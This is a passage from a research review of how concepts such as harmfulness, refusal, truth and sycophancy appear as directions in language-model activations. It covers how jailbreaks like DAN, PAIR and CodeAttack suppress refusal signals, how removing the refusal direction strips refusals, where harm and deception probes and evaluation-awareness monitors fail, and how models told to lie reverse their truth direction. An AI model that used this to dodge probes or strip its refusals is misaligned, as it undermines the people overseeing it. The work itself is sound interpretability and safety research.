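The objection doesn't affect the result for the harmfulness direction, but it limits what the test shows about the other direction. "Tends to produce refusal words" is a safer description of that direction than "represents the decision to refuse". The same caution applies to Arditi and colleagues' refusal score, which counts answers that contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". They also used a separate classifier to check whether answers were safe.

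Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried to repeat the test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, with mixed results. Steering with a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen 2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. But in a stricter version that compared the harm direction with random vectors of matched length, it flipped no replies in Llama and pushed them slightly the other way. The causal evidence is therefore better for some models than for others.

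### A detector for requests that the model fails to refuse

If the last content token reflects harmfulness even when the model complies, it should help catch harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into. On harmful requests rewritten as persuasive appeals, Latent Guard was 75% accurate using Qwen2's activations, while Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model Meta trained to flag unsafe text, was 17.8% accurate. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its internal harmfulness signal.

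Latent Guard didn't have this advantage on plainly worded prompts in Llorente-Saguer's test, which ran it on much smaller models. At a threshold that falsely flags 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 58% of the harmful ones, while Llama Guard 3 caught 93%. So the 75% result is stronger evidence that a harmfulness signal persists in persuasive prompts than that Latent Guard is the better detector overall.

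### Harmfulness and refusal in the model's answer

If harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts, the same two directions should also turn up at other positions. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for them in the model's answers. They took the two prompt directions from the same tokens as Zhao and colleagues, then computed two more from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the answer:

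answer harmfulness = mean over harmful answers − mean over harmless answers

answer refusal = mean over refusals − mean over harmful answers

They got the harmful answers by removing the refusal direction from the model as it ran. The refusals and the harmful answers respond to the same prompts, so the second subtraction holds the request fixed, though the wording of the responses still differs.

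In Llama 3.1 8B at layer 27, each concept's prompt and answer directions were similar, while the harmfulness and refusal directions were much less similar to each other. This is good evidence that the prompt directions don't just reflect peculiarities of two tokens. But at layer 12, all four directions lay close to one shared axis. Someone who looked only at that layer could reasonably conclude that harmfulness and refusal were the same thing, whichever token they chose.

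Qwen 2.5 7B fits the account less well. At layer 27, the prompt and answer directions for harmfulness had a cosine similarity of 0.31, and those for refusal 0.30. But the harmfulness and refusal directions within the answer had a similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.27 in Llama. The two answer directions were therefore more similar to each other than either was to the prompt direction for the same concept. A cosine of 0.69 means that harmful answers lie roughly between harmless answers and refusals, so a single axis would describe much of the difference among all three.

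Chua and colleagues report that the four-direction structure appears in five model families. This is less surprising than it sounds, because their method of choosing layers favours those where harmfulness and refusal are far apart and the two versions of each concept are close together. Even at the chosen layers, the separation on the prompt side varied and was clearest in Llama and Gemma.

They also measured how successful jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) affect the two prompt directions. In Llama, requests that gave the model a persona without rules (DAN) activated harmfulness but suppressed refusal. Requests that another model had reworded to seem innocent (PAIR) suppressed harmfulness but activated refusal, and requests disguised as code (CodeAttack) suppressed both. The two signals can therefore vary independently, which would not happen if both were noisy versions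 of one direction. But the PAIR result doesn't fit the label "refusal" well, because the refusal direction was active on prompts that the model answered.

Yeo and colleagues found a similar imbalance using a different method. They compared jailbreak prompts with plainly harmful versions of the same requests. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% less active on the jailbreaks and the harm features 49% less active. In Llama, the drops were 40% for the refusal features and 10% for the harm features.

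In HARC, Chua and colleagues also tried to repair the separation by fine-tuning the models so that harmful requests would activate both directions, in the prompt and in the answer. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43% to 9% in Llama and from 63% to 13% in Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced it to 16% and 26%, respectively. CodeAttack remained the hardest to stop, perhaps because it produces little harm signal to connect to refusal.

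### Separate concepts or stages of one computation

A model could compute whether a request is harmful at the last content token, then use the result at the template tokens to produce a refusal. The directions extracted at these two positions would then belong to different stages of one computation. They could still represent different concepts, since harmfulness would be an input to the refusal decision rather than the decision itself. It is harder to tell whether the later direction contains anything beyond a transformed copy of the earlier one.

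There is good evidence that harmfulness contributes to refusal. Yeo and colleagues suppressed features tied to particular kinds of harm and measured the refusal features on the template tokens. Refusal activity fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they suppressed random features. The remaining refusal activity might come from harm features they missed or from something other than harm.

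Reblitz-Richardson studied the same link in OLMo 3 7B with activation patching, copying activations between matched requests either in full or only along chosen directions. The harm direction alone reproduced about 33% of the full patch's effect on refusal. Sixteen directions for moral content reproduced 24% of the effect on refusal but 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgements. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on harm and to make little use of the model's other moral representations. However, the estimates come from only 42 pairs of requests, and the result differed in Llama 3.1 8B, where the broader moral directions affected refusal about as much as they affected judgement.

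Other experiments test whether the harm signal survives when refusal is removed. When Reblitz-Richardson removed OLMo's refusal direction, the refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgements barely changed. In Llama, removing the direction lowered judgement accuracy from 75% to 60%. Llorente-Saguer compared four small chat models with public versions from which others had removed the refusal direction, and could detect harmful requests almost equally well in both. The harm signal can therefore survive without refusal, though in some models the two share more mechanisms.

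Another way to separate the two concepts is to track them through training, since they might appear at different times. Ai2 publishes OLMo's intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can extract directions at each stage. Reblitz-Richardson found that the directions for moral content formed during pretraining and rotated by about 40 degrees in the first stage of chat training. The finished model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the direction extracted from the base model using the same kind of contrast. Directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so sampling noise can't explain the low similarity. This suggests that chat training builds a largely new refusal direction.

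An exploratory project tracked harmfulness directions through 39 OLMo checkpoints. Directions from late in pretraining could change how often the finished chat model refused, but only modestly, and directions from any stage of chat training worked much better. This fits the idea that a harm signal forms first and chat training then connects it to refusal. The earliest checkpoints are harder to interpret because their directions probably detected vocabulary to a large extent. Even near the start of training, harm directions separated the prompts with AUROCs of about 0.9, but the scores dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8 after the researchers reworded the test prompts.

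Llorente-Saguer found an average angle of 73 degrees between two harm directions taken at the same layer and on the same prompts, one from the maximum over the prompt's tokens and the other from the last template token. The angle alone can't show whether these directions represent two separate features or one feature in two forms. An MLP can change a copied signal's direction so much that it hardly resembles the original, as in the worked example with three numbers.

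A more decisive test would use all four groups of requests to compute the directions, instead of using two to define clusters and the other two to check them. At any one token, taking each group's name to stand for its mean activation:

harmfulness part = ½ × [(refused harmful − refused harmless) + (accepted harmful − accepted harmless)]

refusal part = ½ × [(refused harmful − accepted harmful) + (refused harmless − accepted harmless)]

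The first formula compares requests that got the same response, and the second compares requests of the same harmfulness. The two parts add up to refused harmful minus accepted harmless, which is the ordinary difference-in-means vector. Researchers could compute both parts at both tokens. If the token position decides which concept is present, the harmfulness part should be large at the last content token and close to zero at the prompt-end position. If it is large at both, the prompt-end position contains both concepts, and the ordinary method finds refusal there only because refusal is the larger part.

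The groups would need careful matching, because the harmful requests a model accepts may be milder than those it refuses, and the refusal part would then partly reflect severity. Refusals unrelated to harm, such as when a model declines because it can't open a file, would provide a further check. If the direction at the prompt-end position is also active for those refusals, it can't be just a transformed copy of harmfulness.

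## The view that the signal is spread over many tokens and layers

On the third view, a concept may have no single right extraction site, although the first two views assume that it does. An answer that favours tradition over novelty usually does so across several sentences, so each token may carry part of the signal, along with unrelated information such as the current word and a guess at the next one. A direction extracted from one token would then capture only part of the signal, and a score from one token would be noisy. Averaging across tokens keeps what they have in common and lets the rest cancel out.

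A little arithmetic shows when this should work. Suppose a probe scores every token along one direction. Of the n tokens in a text, k carry a signal of size s and the rest carry none, and every score also contains independent noise with standard deviation σ. Then:

signal-to-noise ratio at one token with the signal = s / σ

signal-to-noise ratio of the average = (k / √n) × (s / σ)

Averaging activations over all n tokens in a text gives a clearer signal than a single well-chosen token when more than √n tokens carry the signal, assuming the noise is independent across tokens. For a 100-token text, the threshold is ten tokens. The average is ten times as clear as a single signal-carrying token if all 100 carry the signal, but only half as clear if five do. In practice the gain is smaller because attention copies information between tokens, so their noise is not independent.

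### Steering with part of an answer

Han and colleagues tested the idea by computing steering vectors from different parts of a model's answers. They studied the ten basic human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and tradition. Starting from 26,334 real user queries, they generated answers and had GPT-4o-mini sort them by whether they expressed a given value. Each value's vector was the difference between the two groups' mean response activations. "Intrinsic" vectors came from answers written without a system prompt, and "prompted" vectors came from answers written with one that told the model to prioritise the value.

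They then recomputed the vectors from only the first five, middle five or last five tokens of each answer. They steered with each vector at a strength of 5 while each model filled in Schwartz's questionnaire, which uses a six-point scale. Without steering, the average score was about 2.9 for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the change from these baselines.

| Model | Vector | All tokens | First five | Middle five | Last five |
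|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Intrinsic | +2.43 | +2.10 | +0.13 | +0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Prompted | +2.84 | +2.29 | +0.81 | +1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Intrinsic | +1.42 | −0.12 | −1.41 | −1.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | +1.88 | +0.62 | −1.76 | −1.20 |

The all-token vector was the strongest in every row, and Han and colleagues conclude that information about values is distributed across the whole response. The Qwen results only partly support this, because the first five tokens alone produced 86% of the full effect for the intrinsic vectors and 81% for the prompted ones, while the middle five produced much less. If the signal were spread evenly, the middle five should have done about as well as the first five.

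In Llama, five of the six short-span vectors lowered the score for the value they were supposed to promote. Sampling noise is an unlikely cause, because each vector averages over a very large number of answers. For the same reason, the number of tokens per answer probably matters little. Five random tokens from each answer would give nearly the same vector as all of them. The full average adds a variety of positions, which can cancel out whatever is peculiar to the opening, middle or end.

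The drops could also come from steering too hard. A vector averaged over five tokens may be longer than one averaged over all tokens, because differences peculiar to one stretch of the answer don't cancel out, and a longer vector steers the model harder at the same strength. Han and colleagues kept the strength at 5 and don't mention rescaling the vectors to equal length. For their main experiments on Qwen they used 4, the highest strength that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by less than five points. A model steered too hard may score low for reasons unrelated to its values. Repeating the comparison with vectors of equal length, at several strengths, would show how much of the gap remains.

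In the same study, logistic regression probes trained on these activations detected value expression well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.95. But steering with their weights produced only 61% to 71% of the effect of the difference-in-means vectors. A probe's high accuracy on pooled activations therefore doesn't guarantee that its direction is good for steering.

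### Pooling rules compared on detection tasks

Noise in a single token's activations is a bigger problem for detection than for extracting a direction. A researcher extracting a direction can average out the noise over thousands of texts, but a probe has to score one text at a time.

Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on three behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the best method depended on the behaviour. For high-stakes conversations, the probes that used every token did best. On real conversations unlike the training data, logistic regression with mean pooling had an AUROC of 0.774, attention pooling 0.755 and difference-in-means with mean pooling 0.737. Both last-token probes scored about 0.69. Bajwa and Poesio note that last-token probes also did poorly in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Pooling should help here because whether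 much is at stake can depend on details anywhere in a conversation.

Sycophancy gave the opposite result. In these data, a user who claims to be a professor states a belief, and the assistant replies in one sentence, such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany." The sycophantic and candid replies begin with the same words and usually differ only in the final content word. Last-token probes performed best, with an AUROC of 0.879 for difference-in-means on an unfamiliar topic (arithmetic), and mean-pooled probes performed worst. The two Bishkek replies have 12 and 14 tokens, so by the √n rule at least four of them would have to carry the signal for averaging to help.

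Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer for all their probes by testing a mean-pooled probe, which gives mean pooling an advantage. This makes the last token's better result on sycophancy more convincing and mean pooling's better result on high-stakes conversations somewhat less convincing. For deception, the ranking depended on how they fitted the probe. On new data, logistic regression scored 0.722 with mean pooling and 0.571 with the last token, but difference-in-means scored 0.696 with the last token.

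In longer texts, the signal may sit in a few tokens whose position varies. For example, a hallucinated answer can be wrong in a single name or date. The last token may not retain that detail and averaging over tokens dilutes it, but taking the maximum over tokens can detect it wherever it occurs. In the hallucination detection experiments in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), maximum pooling beat mean pooling in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 1.5 to 2.1 AUROC points. Both methods used the same features and tuning budget, so the pooling rule was the main difference.

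Hazenoot and colleagues found smaller differences when they classified sentences from company reports and news as environmental, social or governance-related (ESG). Their best environmental probe used the last token and was 95.1% accurate, but the same model reached 95.0% with maximum pooling, which was slightly more accurate than the last token in two of the four models. Maximum pooling was best for the other two topics. On social sentences, it beat the last token in all four models, by 0.7 to 1.9 points. On governance sentences, the best maximum-pooled probe was 86.4% accurate, within half a point of the best last-token probe.

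They suggest that environmental content is the easiest to recognise, so the last token may hold a good enough summary, while the maximum helps with harder topics by picking up a few strong signals. The margins are too small to test that explanation and are closer to those in the conceptor comparison, where choosing between the mean and the last token made almost no difference.

Mean pooling never gave the highest accuracy in the ESG study, but it had two other advantages. One was that its accuracy depended less on the prompt's wording. Hazenoot and colleagues put each sentence inside a fixed prompt, and across seven wordings of the governance prompt, the accuracy of last-token probes varied by 3.2 to 4.8 points, compared with 0.6 to 2.4 for mean-pooled probes. The last token comes after the question, so its activation would naturally depend more on how the question is worded.

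Mean pooling was also better for measuring how much of a text concerns a topic. The researchers built ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences on the topic. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the number of on-topic sentences was 0.82 to 0.93 with mean pooling, compared with 0.61 to 0.89 with the pooling rule that had been most accurate on single sentences, usually the last token or the maximum. One strong sentence may be enough to produce a high maximum, so more sentences add little to it, whereas each additional on-topic sentence raises the mean.

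*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of compliance probes in 20 domains, gives the strongest evidence against averaging. Difference-in-means probes had an average AUROC of 0.952 at the last token, 0.885 with maximum pooling and 0.853 with the mean over all tokens. The loss from averaging was statistically significant in 15 domains. But averaging over only the response tokens raised the AUROC to 0.932, so about four-fifths of the loss came from including the prompt. A comparison between the mean and the last token can therefore depend heavily on which tokens are averaged.

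### Nemotron's missing signal at the last token

A signal that is absent at the last token but present in the average over all tokens would be good evidence for the spread-out view. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* seems to report such a case in Nemotron3-49B. It was the one model of six in which the last token separated test prompts from real use only in the first few layers, with an AUROC of about 0.8. When the researchers averaged over all the prompt's tokens instead, they could also distinguish the two sets of prompts in the middle and later layers. They suggest that Nemotron's later training may have spread the signal more widely across the tokens.

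However, the averaged scores had an AUROC of about 0.3, meaning that test prompts usually scored as more like real use than the real conversations did. This is as far from chance as 0.7, but the direction of the difference depended on the benchmark. A decision threshold set on maths problems and factual questions gave below-chance accuracy on MASK, an honesty benchmark.

So the average contains information that distinguishes the test prompts from the real conversations, but that information may not be about being tested. The two sets also differ in topic, style and length, and an average over every token easily picks up such differences. A monitor that relied on them would fail on new kinds of test. The study reports the averaged result only for Nemotron, so it doesn't show whether averaging would have produced the same reversal in the other five models.

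### Averages that mix two concepts

Averaging can also combine directions that stand for different concepts. Zhao and colleagues' account of harmfulness and refusal shows why this matters. Suppose a harmful request adds 1 along a harmfulness direction at the last content token, and a refusal adds 1 along a perpendicular direction at the prompt-end position. Averaging the two tokens gives:

| Request | Harmfulness | Refusal | Score along the averaged direction |
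|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Harmful, accepted | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Harmless, accepted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged direction is (0.5, 0.5), the difference between the first row and the last. A harmful request that the model accepts scores 0.25, halfway between the scores of the two groups that defined the direction, so a threshold at the midpoint can't classify it. These requests are the most important for a monitor to catch, and a probe at the last content token alone would give them the full harmfulness score.

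More data wouldn't separate concepts that averaging has mixed together, because the mixing isn't noise. Averaging is safe when the tokens carry the same concept, but that is also what has to be shown to support the third view. Good results from mean pooling don't show it, since a mixture of two concepts can classify very well as long as the two occur together in the test data.

### What attention pooling learns

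Attention pooling seems to avoid the choice by learning which tokens to use. With q for the query vector, v for the scoring vector and a(t) for the activation at token t:

weight(t) = exp(q · a(t)) / sum of exp(q · a) over all tokens

score = sum over all tokens of weight(t) × (v · a(t))

If q is zero, every token gets the same weight and the result is mean pooling. If q matches one token much better than the others, the result is close to reading that token alone. In a 50-token text, a token whose relevance number is 5 above all the rest gets 75% of the weight, and one that is 10 above gets 99.8%. The last token is often distinctive, such as a full stop or a template marker, so q can match it. The same probe can therefore learn either mean pooling or something close to last-token reading, and training moves it towards whichever works better on the training data.

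Bajwa and Poesio's experiments roughly fit this pattern. On sycophancy, attention pooling had an AUROC of 0.974 on held-out data of the same kind, compared with 0.976 for the best last-token probe. In one example, it placed 38% of its weight on the token that gave the answer. On high-stakes conversations, it did about as well as mean pooling. It was slightly better on data like the training set (0.996 against 0.993) and slightly worse on unfamiliar conversations (0.755 against 0.774), perhaps because the tokens that were useful in training were less useful there.

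A probe's learned weights are weak evidence about where a concept is located. If ten tokens carry the same information, the probe can classify correctly using any one of them, so a high weight on the last token doesn't mean the others lack the signal.

Learning the weights also takes data. A linear probe with fixed pooling learns one vector, while an attention probe learns two. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on as few as one positive example to detect spam and dishonest answers, using mean, maximum, last-token, softmax and attention pooling. With one to ten positives, adding hundreds or thousands of negatives improved the AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty compared with using equal numbers of positives and negatives. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost vanished.

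These figures are averages over the five best probes, so they don't show which pooling rule works best. Tyagi and Heimersheim held back no positive examples for tuning, because a developer who has caught a model misbehaving only a few times couldn't spare any. That developer couldn't compare pooling rules either, and would have to choose one in advance.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes two rules that fall between the mean and the maximum and don't need a query vector. Softmax pooling weights each token by the probe's own score for it, so high-scoring tokens count for more but don't completely decide the result. A sliding-window probe first averages the scores of neighbouring tokens, then takes a softmax-weighted average of the windows. The sliding-window probe suits a signal that fills a sentence or two of a long text, because a single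 odd token has little effect on a window's average.

### Combining layers

The argument for averaging is weaker for layers than for tokens. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers share much of their noise as well as their signal. If the noise in any two of n scores has a correlation of ρ:

noise in the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Averaging over 31 layers whose noise has a correlation of 0.9 removes only 5% of the noise, compared with 82% if the noise were independent. Combining layers could still help if different layers carried different parts of the concept, but a plain average would then have the same mixing problem as averaging over tokens.

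Hazenoot and colleagues combine layers more flexibly. They train a separate classifier on every layer except the earliest, 31 of them in Llama 3.1 8B and 59 in Gemma 4 31B, then train another classifier on the scores these produce. The best of these probes came within 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points of models fine-tuned for the task. But the researchers didn't evaluate each layer's classifier on its own, so the results don't show how much combining layers contributed. They also warn against using the final classifier's weights to locate the concept, because the layers' scores are so highly correlated that the weights are unstable.

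Bajwa and Poesio found that the steering effect was spread across neighbouring layers instead of concentrated in one, so they steered five consecutive layers at once. Some of that spread is expected even if the model uses the concept at only one layer, because a vector added earlier normally stays in the residual stream. They computed a separate direction for each of the five layers, so their method works whether or not those directions are the same.

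## Do directions from different layers point the same way?

When Bajwa and Poesio steered five neighbouring layers, they computed a separate direction for each. That is only necessary if a concept's direction changes from layer to layer. Cosine similarity can show whether it does, but the literature uses the word "rotation" for two different comparisons:

persistence = cosine between a concept's direction at layer 10 and the same concept's direction at layer 20

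divergence = cosine between a concept's directions under two kinds of prompt, both read at layer 20

Comparing directions across layers and comparing them across prompts can give opposite results. Suppose the direction for truth turns by 60 degrees between layers 10 and 20, in the same way under honest prompts and lying prompts. The cosine between the two layers' directions is then 0.5, while the cosine between the two kinds of prompt is 1 at every layer.

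### True and false statements under honest and lying prompts

The most detailed study of divergence, *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), concerns lying. The researchers asked three chat models, one each from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, whether simple statements such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country" were true or false. In the honest condition, the system prompt described a helpful assistant. In the lying condition, it told the model to give false answers, and the researchers wrote 156 versions of that instruction. For each condition, they took the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at every layer. They labelled each statement by whether it was actually true, whatever the model answered. Their main analysis excludes trials in which the model disobeyed.

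In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the true and false statements formed separate clusters, and the honest and lying directions were nearly parallel. From about layer 9 of 32, the angle between the two directions grew. They were perpendicular in the middle layers and almost opposite by the later ones.

To put a number on this, Yang and colleagues used the largest fall in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half:

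rotation score = largest value of (cosine at an early layer − cosine at a late layer)

The score is 0 if the cosine never falls and 2 if it goes from 1 to −1.

They computed the same score for three other tasks. In the sycophancy task, the user states a wrong opinion and the system prompt tells the model to agree. In the spatial task, Alice and Bob face each other across a table, and the model has to say whether an object is on the left or right, from Alice's point of view in one condition and Bob's in the other. The hallucination task, meant as a negative control, compares questions the model gets right at least eight times in ten with questions it gets wrong at least that often, with no instruction to change the answer.

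| Task | Prompt versions | Mean rotation score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial perspective | 20 | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The p-values come from a permutation test in which the researchers shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times, recomputing both directions and the score each time. For lying and spatial perspective, shuffled labels almost never gave a score as high as the real one. For sycophancy they did so 63% of the time, so the test doesn't support the claim that sycophancy shows the same rotation. The score can be high even when both directions are mostly noise, because it takes the largest fall over many pairs of layers.

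The hallucination result has the opposite problem, because the control shows more rotation than chance would produce. Yang and colleagues note that true and false statements separate less well there and form curved patterns in the late layers, so a single direction describes them poorly. The score also omits the starting value, so 0.88 could mean a fall from 0.9 to almost 0 or from 0.3 to about −0.6.

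### A turning direction or a growing one

The lying result seems to show the model taking its direction for truth and turning it around. But two directions that never turn would produce the same measurements. Suppose the model has a truth direction, which is the same under both kinds of prompt, and a separate direction for the answer it is about to give. An honest model answers "True" to true statements, and a lying model answers "False" to them. Labelling the statements by their actual truth then gives:

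honest direction = truth part + answer part

lying direction = truth part − answer part

If the two parts are perpendicular, with lengths t and a, the cosine between the honest and lying directions is (t² − a²) / (t² + a²). It depends only on how large the answer part is compared with the truth part:

| Answer part ÷ truth part | Cosine between honest and lying directions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
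| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.60 |
| 3 | −0.80 |

An answer part that starts at zero and grows from layer to layer would therefore look like a smooth rotation. The spatial task doesn't help decide between the two accounts, because Bob's correct answer is always the opposite of Alice's.

Work on the same Llama model fits the idea that an answer forms in the middle layers. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), Long, Fu and colleagues used linear probes to predict the "True" or "False" that the instruction called for. The probes worked under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts, with accuracy peaking near layer 14. A sparse autoencoder's features also differed most between truthful and deceptive prompts around layers 10 to 15. Long and colleagues suggest that the factual signal survives and that later layers reverse the choice of word, though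 they say their probes can't prove this. The probes also can't distinguish a statement's truth from the required answer, because every true statement within one condition calls for the same answer.

The two parts can be separated by combining the conditions:

truth part = ½ × (honest direction + lying direction)

answer part = ½ × (honest direction − lying direction)

If the truth part keeps its length into the late layers, the model still represents the truth while it prepares to lie. If that part shrinks to nothing, the reversal has replaced it. Researchers could also test whether a reversal occurs without deception by asking an honest model to write "False" for true statements and "True" for false ones, as a code that the user understands.

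One result might count against the answer explanation. For six of the lying prompts, Yang and colleagues also computed the score on trials in which the model told the truth instead of lying. If only the answer mattered, the score should have been near zero, but it was 1.03, compared with 1.45 for successful lies. Still, six prompts are very few, and the sycophancy test shows that noise can produce scores of that size.

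In the experiment on attention heads, Yang and colleagues ran the model with an honest prompt and replaced the output of individual heads with their average output from lying runs. Only a few heads had much effect on the answer, and the strongest were in layers 13 to 15. When they replaced up to 30 of the top-ranked heads together, the answers and the truth direction both shifted towards what they had been in the lying runs. Replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that rotation and lying seem to have a common cause, but say the experiment doesn't directly show that rotation causes the lie. The rotation could instead result from the lie, because heads that bring in the instruction to lie would change the answer, and a changed answer would change the measured direction.

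On either account, a truth probe that scores activations along the honest direction should still work when the model lies, but only at layers where true and false statements have separated and the honest and lying directions are still nearly parallel. In Llama 3.1 8B the two directions begin to diverge at about layer 9, so only fairly early layers qualify. In the middle layers, where the directions are at right angles, the probe would no longer distinguish true statements from false ones when the model lies. At a late layer, where they are nearly opposite, it would tend to score false statements as true. The reversal also appeared when the prompt didn't tell the model to lie but gave it a role and a motive, such as being a salesperson who needs to make a sale.

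### Following one concept through the layers

None of this shows whether the truth direction under honest prompts is the same at layer 10 and layer 25. Several other studies have measured whether directions stay the same across layers, but for other concepts.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built directions for risk-taking in nine ways, using four chat models with 28 to 34 layers. Some directions came from instructions to take risks in a card game, some from the model's own choices in the game, and others from descriptions of people who take risks or have a certain personality. For most directions, the cosine between versions of the same direction two layers apart was only about 0.5, and at eight layers apart it was close to chance. A "risk persona" direction was the exception, with a cosine of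 about 0.4 to 0.5 even at 14 to 16 layers apart, roughly half the model's depth.

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, found a similar loss across 17 concepts in 29 base models (models without chat training). Henry computed difference-in-means directions at the final token of each text and divided the layers into stretches, each around a peak in how well the two classes separate. The cosine between the directions at the first and last layers of a stretch averaged 0.285, and it was below 0.5 for 91.5% of model-concept pairs. With estimation noise alone, the average would have been about 0.97. Mohammad, in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, likewise found that harm directions learned separately at each layer were reproducible, with cosines above 0.97 between random splits of the data. Henry adds that "rotation" is a loose word for these results, because each direction is measured separately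 and nobody observes one turning into the next.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) reports a more gradual change for mathematical concepts such as groups and metric spaces. Each concept's vector was the mean last-token activation over texts about it, minus the average of these means across all concepts. Vectors at adjacent layers had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity decayed over 10 or 11 layers.

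Directions can also stay similar across more widely separated layers. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied whether models admit to using hints. They added a cue pointing to a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions: an appeal to a Stanford professor, a block of metadata, a hint about how to fool the grader or an unethical tip from an insider. For each cue, they computed a vector from the difference between reasoning that mentions the cue and reasoning that doesn't, at the layer with the most accurate probe. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for the professor (layer 15), the metadata (layer 12) and the insider tip (layer 41) had cosrines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, even though they differed in cue as well as layer.

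But the fourth vector, for the grader hint at layer 7, had cosines of −0.13 to −0.20 with the other three. In the two smaller models, the vectors had no consistent alignment.

| Study | Activations from | Distance between layers | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangloff | last token of a text | 1 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Gangloff | last token of a text | 4 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, most directions | last token of the prompt | 2 | about 0.5 |
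| Kocielnik and colleagues, most directions | last token of the prompt | 8 | near chance |
| Henry | last token of a text | one stretch of layers | 0.285 on average |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, risk persona | average over the response | 14 to 16 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, three cues in Gemma-3 12B | average over the response | 3 to 29 | 0.49 to 0.82 |

Both cases of long-range persistence used an average over the model's response. These directions may persist because such averages partly reflect vocabulary, which contributes to the difference at every layer. In Gangloff's data, averaged embeddings already separated the concepts with an AUROC of about 0.9 before the first layer, while the last token's embedding was at chance. But vocabulary can't be the full explanation, because it is also present at layer 7, where the grader vector matched none of the others. Averaging over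 many positions may also cancel whatever each layer adds at a particular token. Taking both kinds of direction from the same responses could test these explanations, since the existing comparisons change the texts as well as the tokens.

Directions also seem to change faster at some depths than at others. Gangloff's cosines fell into three blocks of layers, with boundaries at about 25% and 70% of the depth in all four models. Nguyen and colleagues note that their unaligned vectors came from very early layers, between 1 and 7. Panickssery and colleagues found that similarity fades more slowly in the second half of Llama 2 7B. A direction taken from the first quarter of a model is therefore the least likely to match one taken later.

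### How a cosine can fall while the concept stays

A low cosine between directions from different layers can mean that the later direction represents something else, but it can also have at least three other causes.

The first follows from the way layers add to the residual stream. If what they add to a difference-in-means direction is perpendicular to the earlier direction, the cosine between the earlier and later directions is:

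cosine = length of earlier difference / length of later difference

A later difference that is 3.5 times as long gives a cosine of 0.29, almost exactly Henry's average, even though the earlier difference is still there in full. To find out whether it is, researchers need the lengths, which they discard when they scale directions to length 1:

share retained = cosine × (length of later difference / length of earlier difference)

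A share near 1 means the old signal is intact along its original direction, and a share near 0 means later layers have removed it. Even an intact signal may matter less, because layer normalisation rescales the whole activation and the old signal now makes up less of it.

The second possibility is that the layers change the directions of all concepts in the same way. Suppose one rotation R turns every concept's vector at layer 10 into its vector at layer 14. For two concepts u and v:

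cosine(Ru, Rv) = cosine(u, v)

Each concept might then have a low cosine with its own earlier version, even though the angles between concepts stayed the same. Gangloff found that the pattern of similarities among mathematical concepts was almost identical from layer to layer, with an agreement of 0.98 to 0.99. A single linear map, fitted on three-quarters of the concepts, also predicted how the remaining quarter would change. Four layers apart, the predicted vectors had cosines of 0.79 to 0.91 with the real ones, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for the unmapped vectors.

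Gangloff also made 20 "pseudo-concepts" by averaging over texts drawn at random. Their vectors drifted at the same rate as the real ones. The drift therefore seems to be a property of the residual stream, and we can learn little from it about what happens to any particular concept. A high cosine between adjacent layers also doesn't show that a vector represents a concept, because the pseudo-concept vectors had cosines of about 0.9 with their versions at the next layer.

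Gangloff used the same texts at every layer, so the vectors at different layers share sampling noise, which can inflate both the 0.98 and the success of the map. In the middle layers, the split-half reliability of a concept's vector was only about 0.70, lower than the cosine between adjacent layers. Vectors from the same texts at neighbouring layers can therefore be more similar than vectors from different texts at the same layer.

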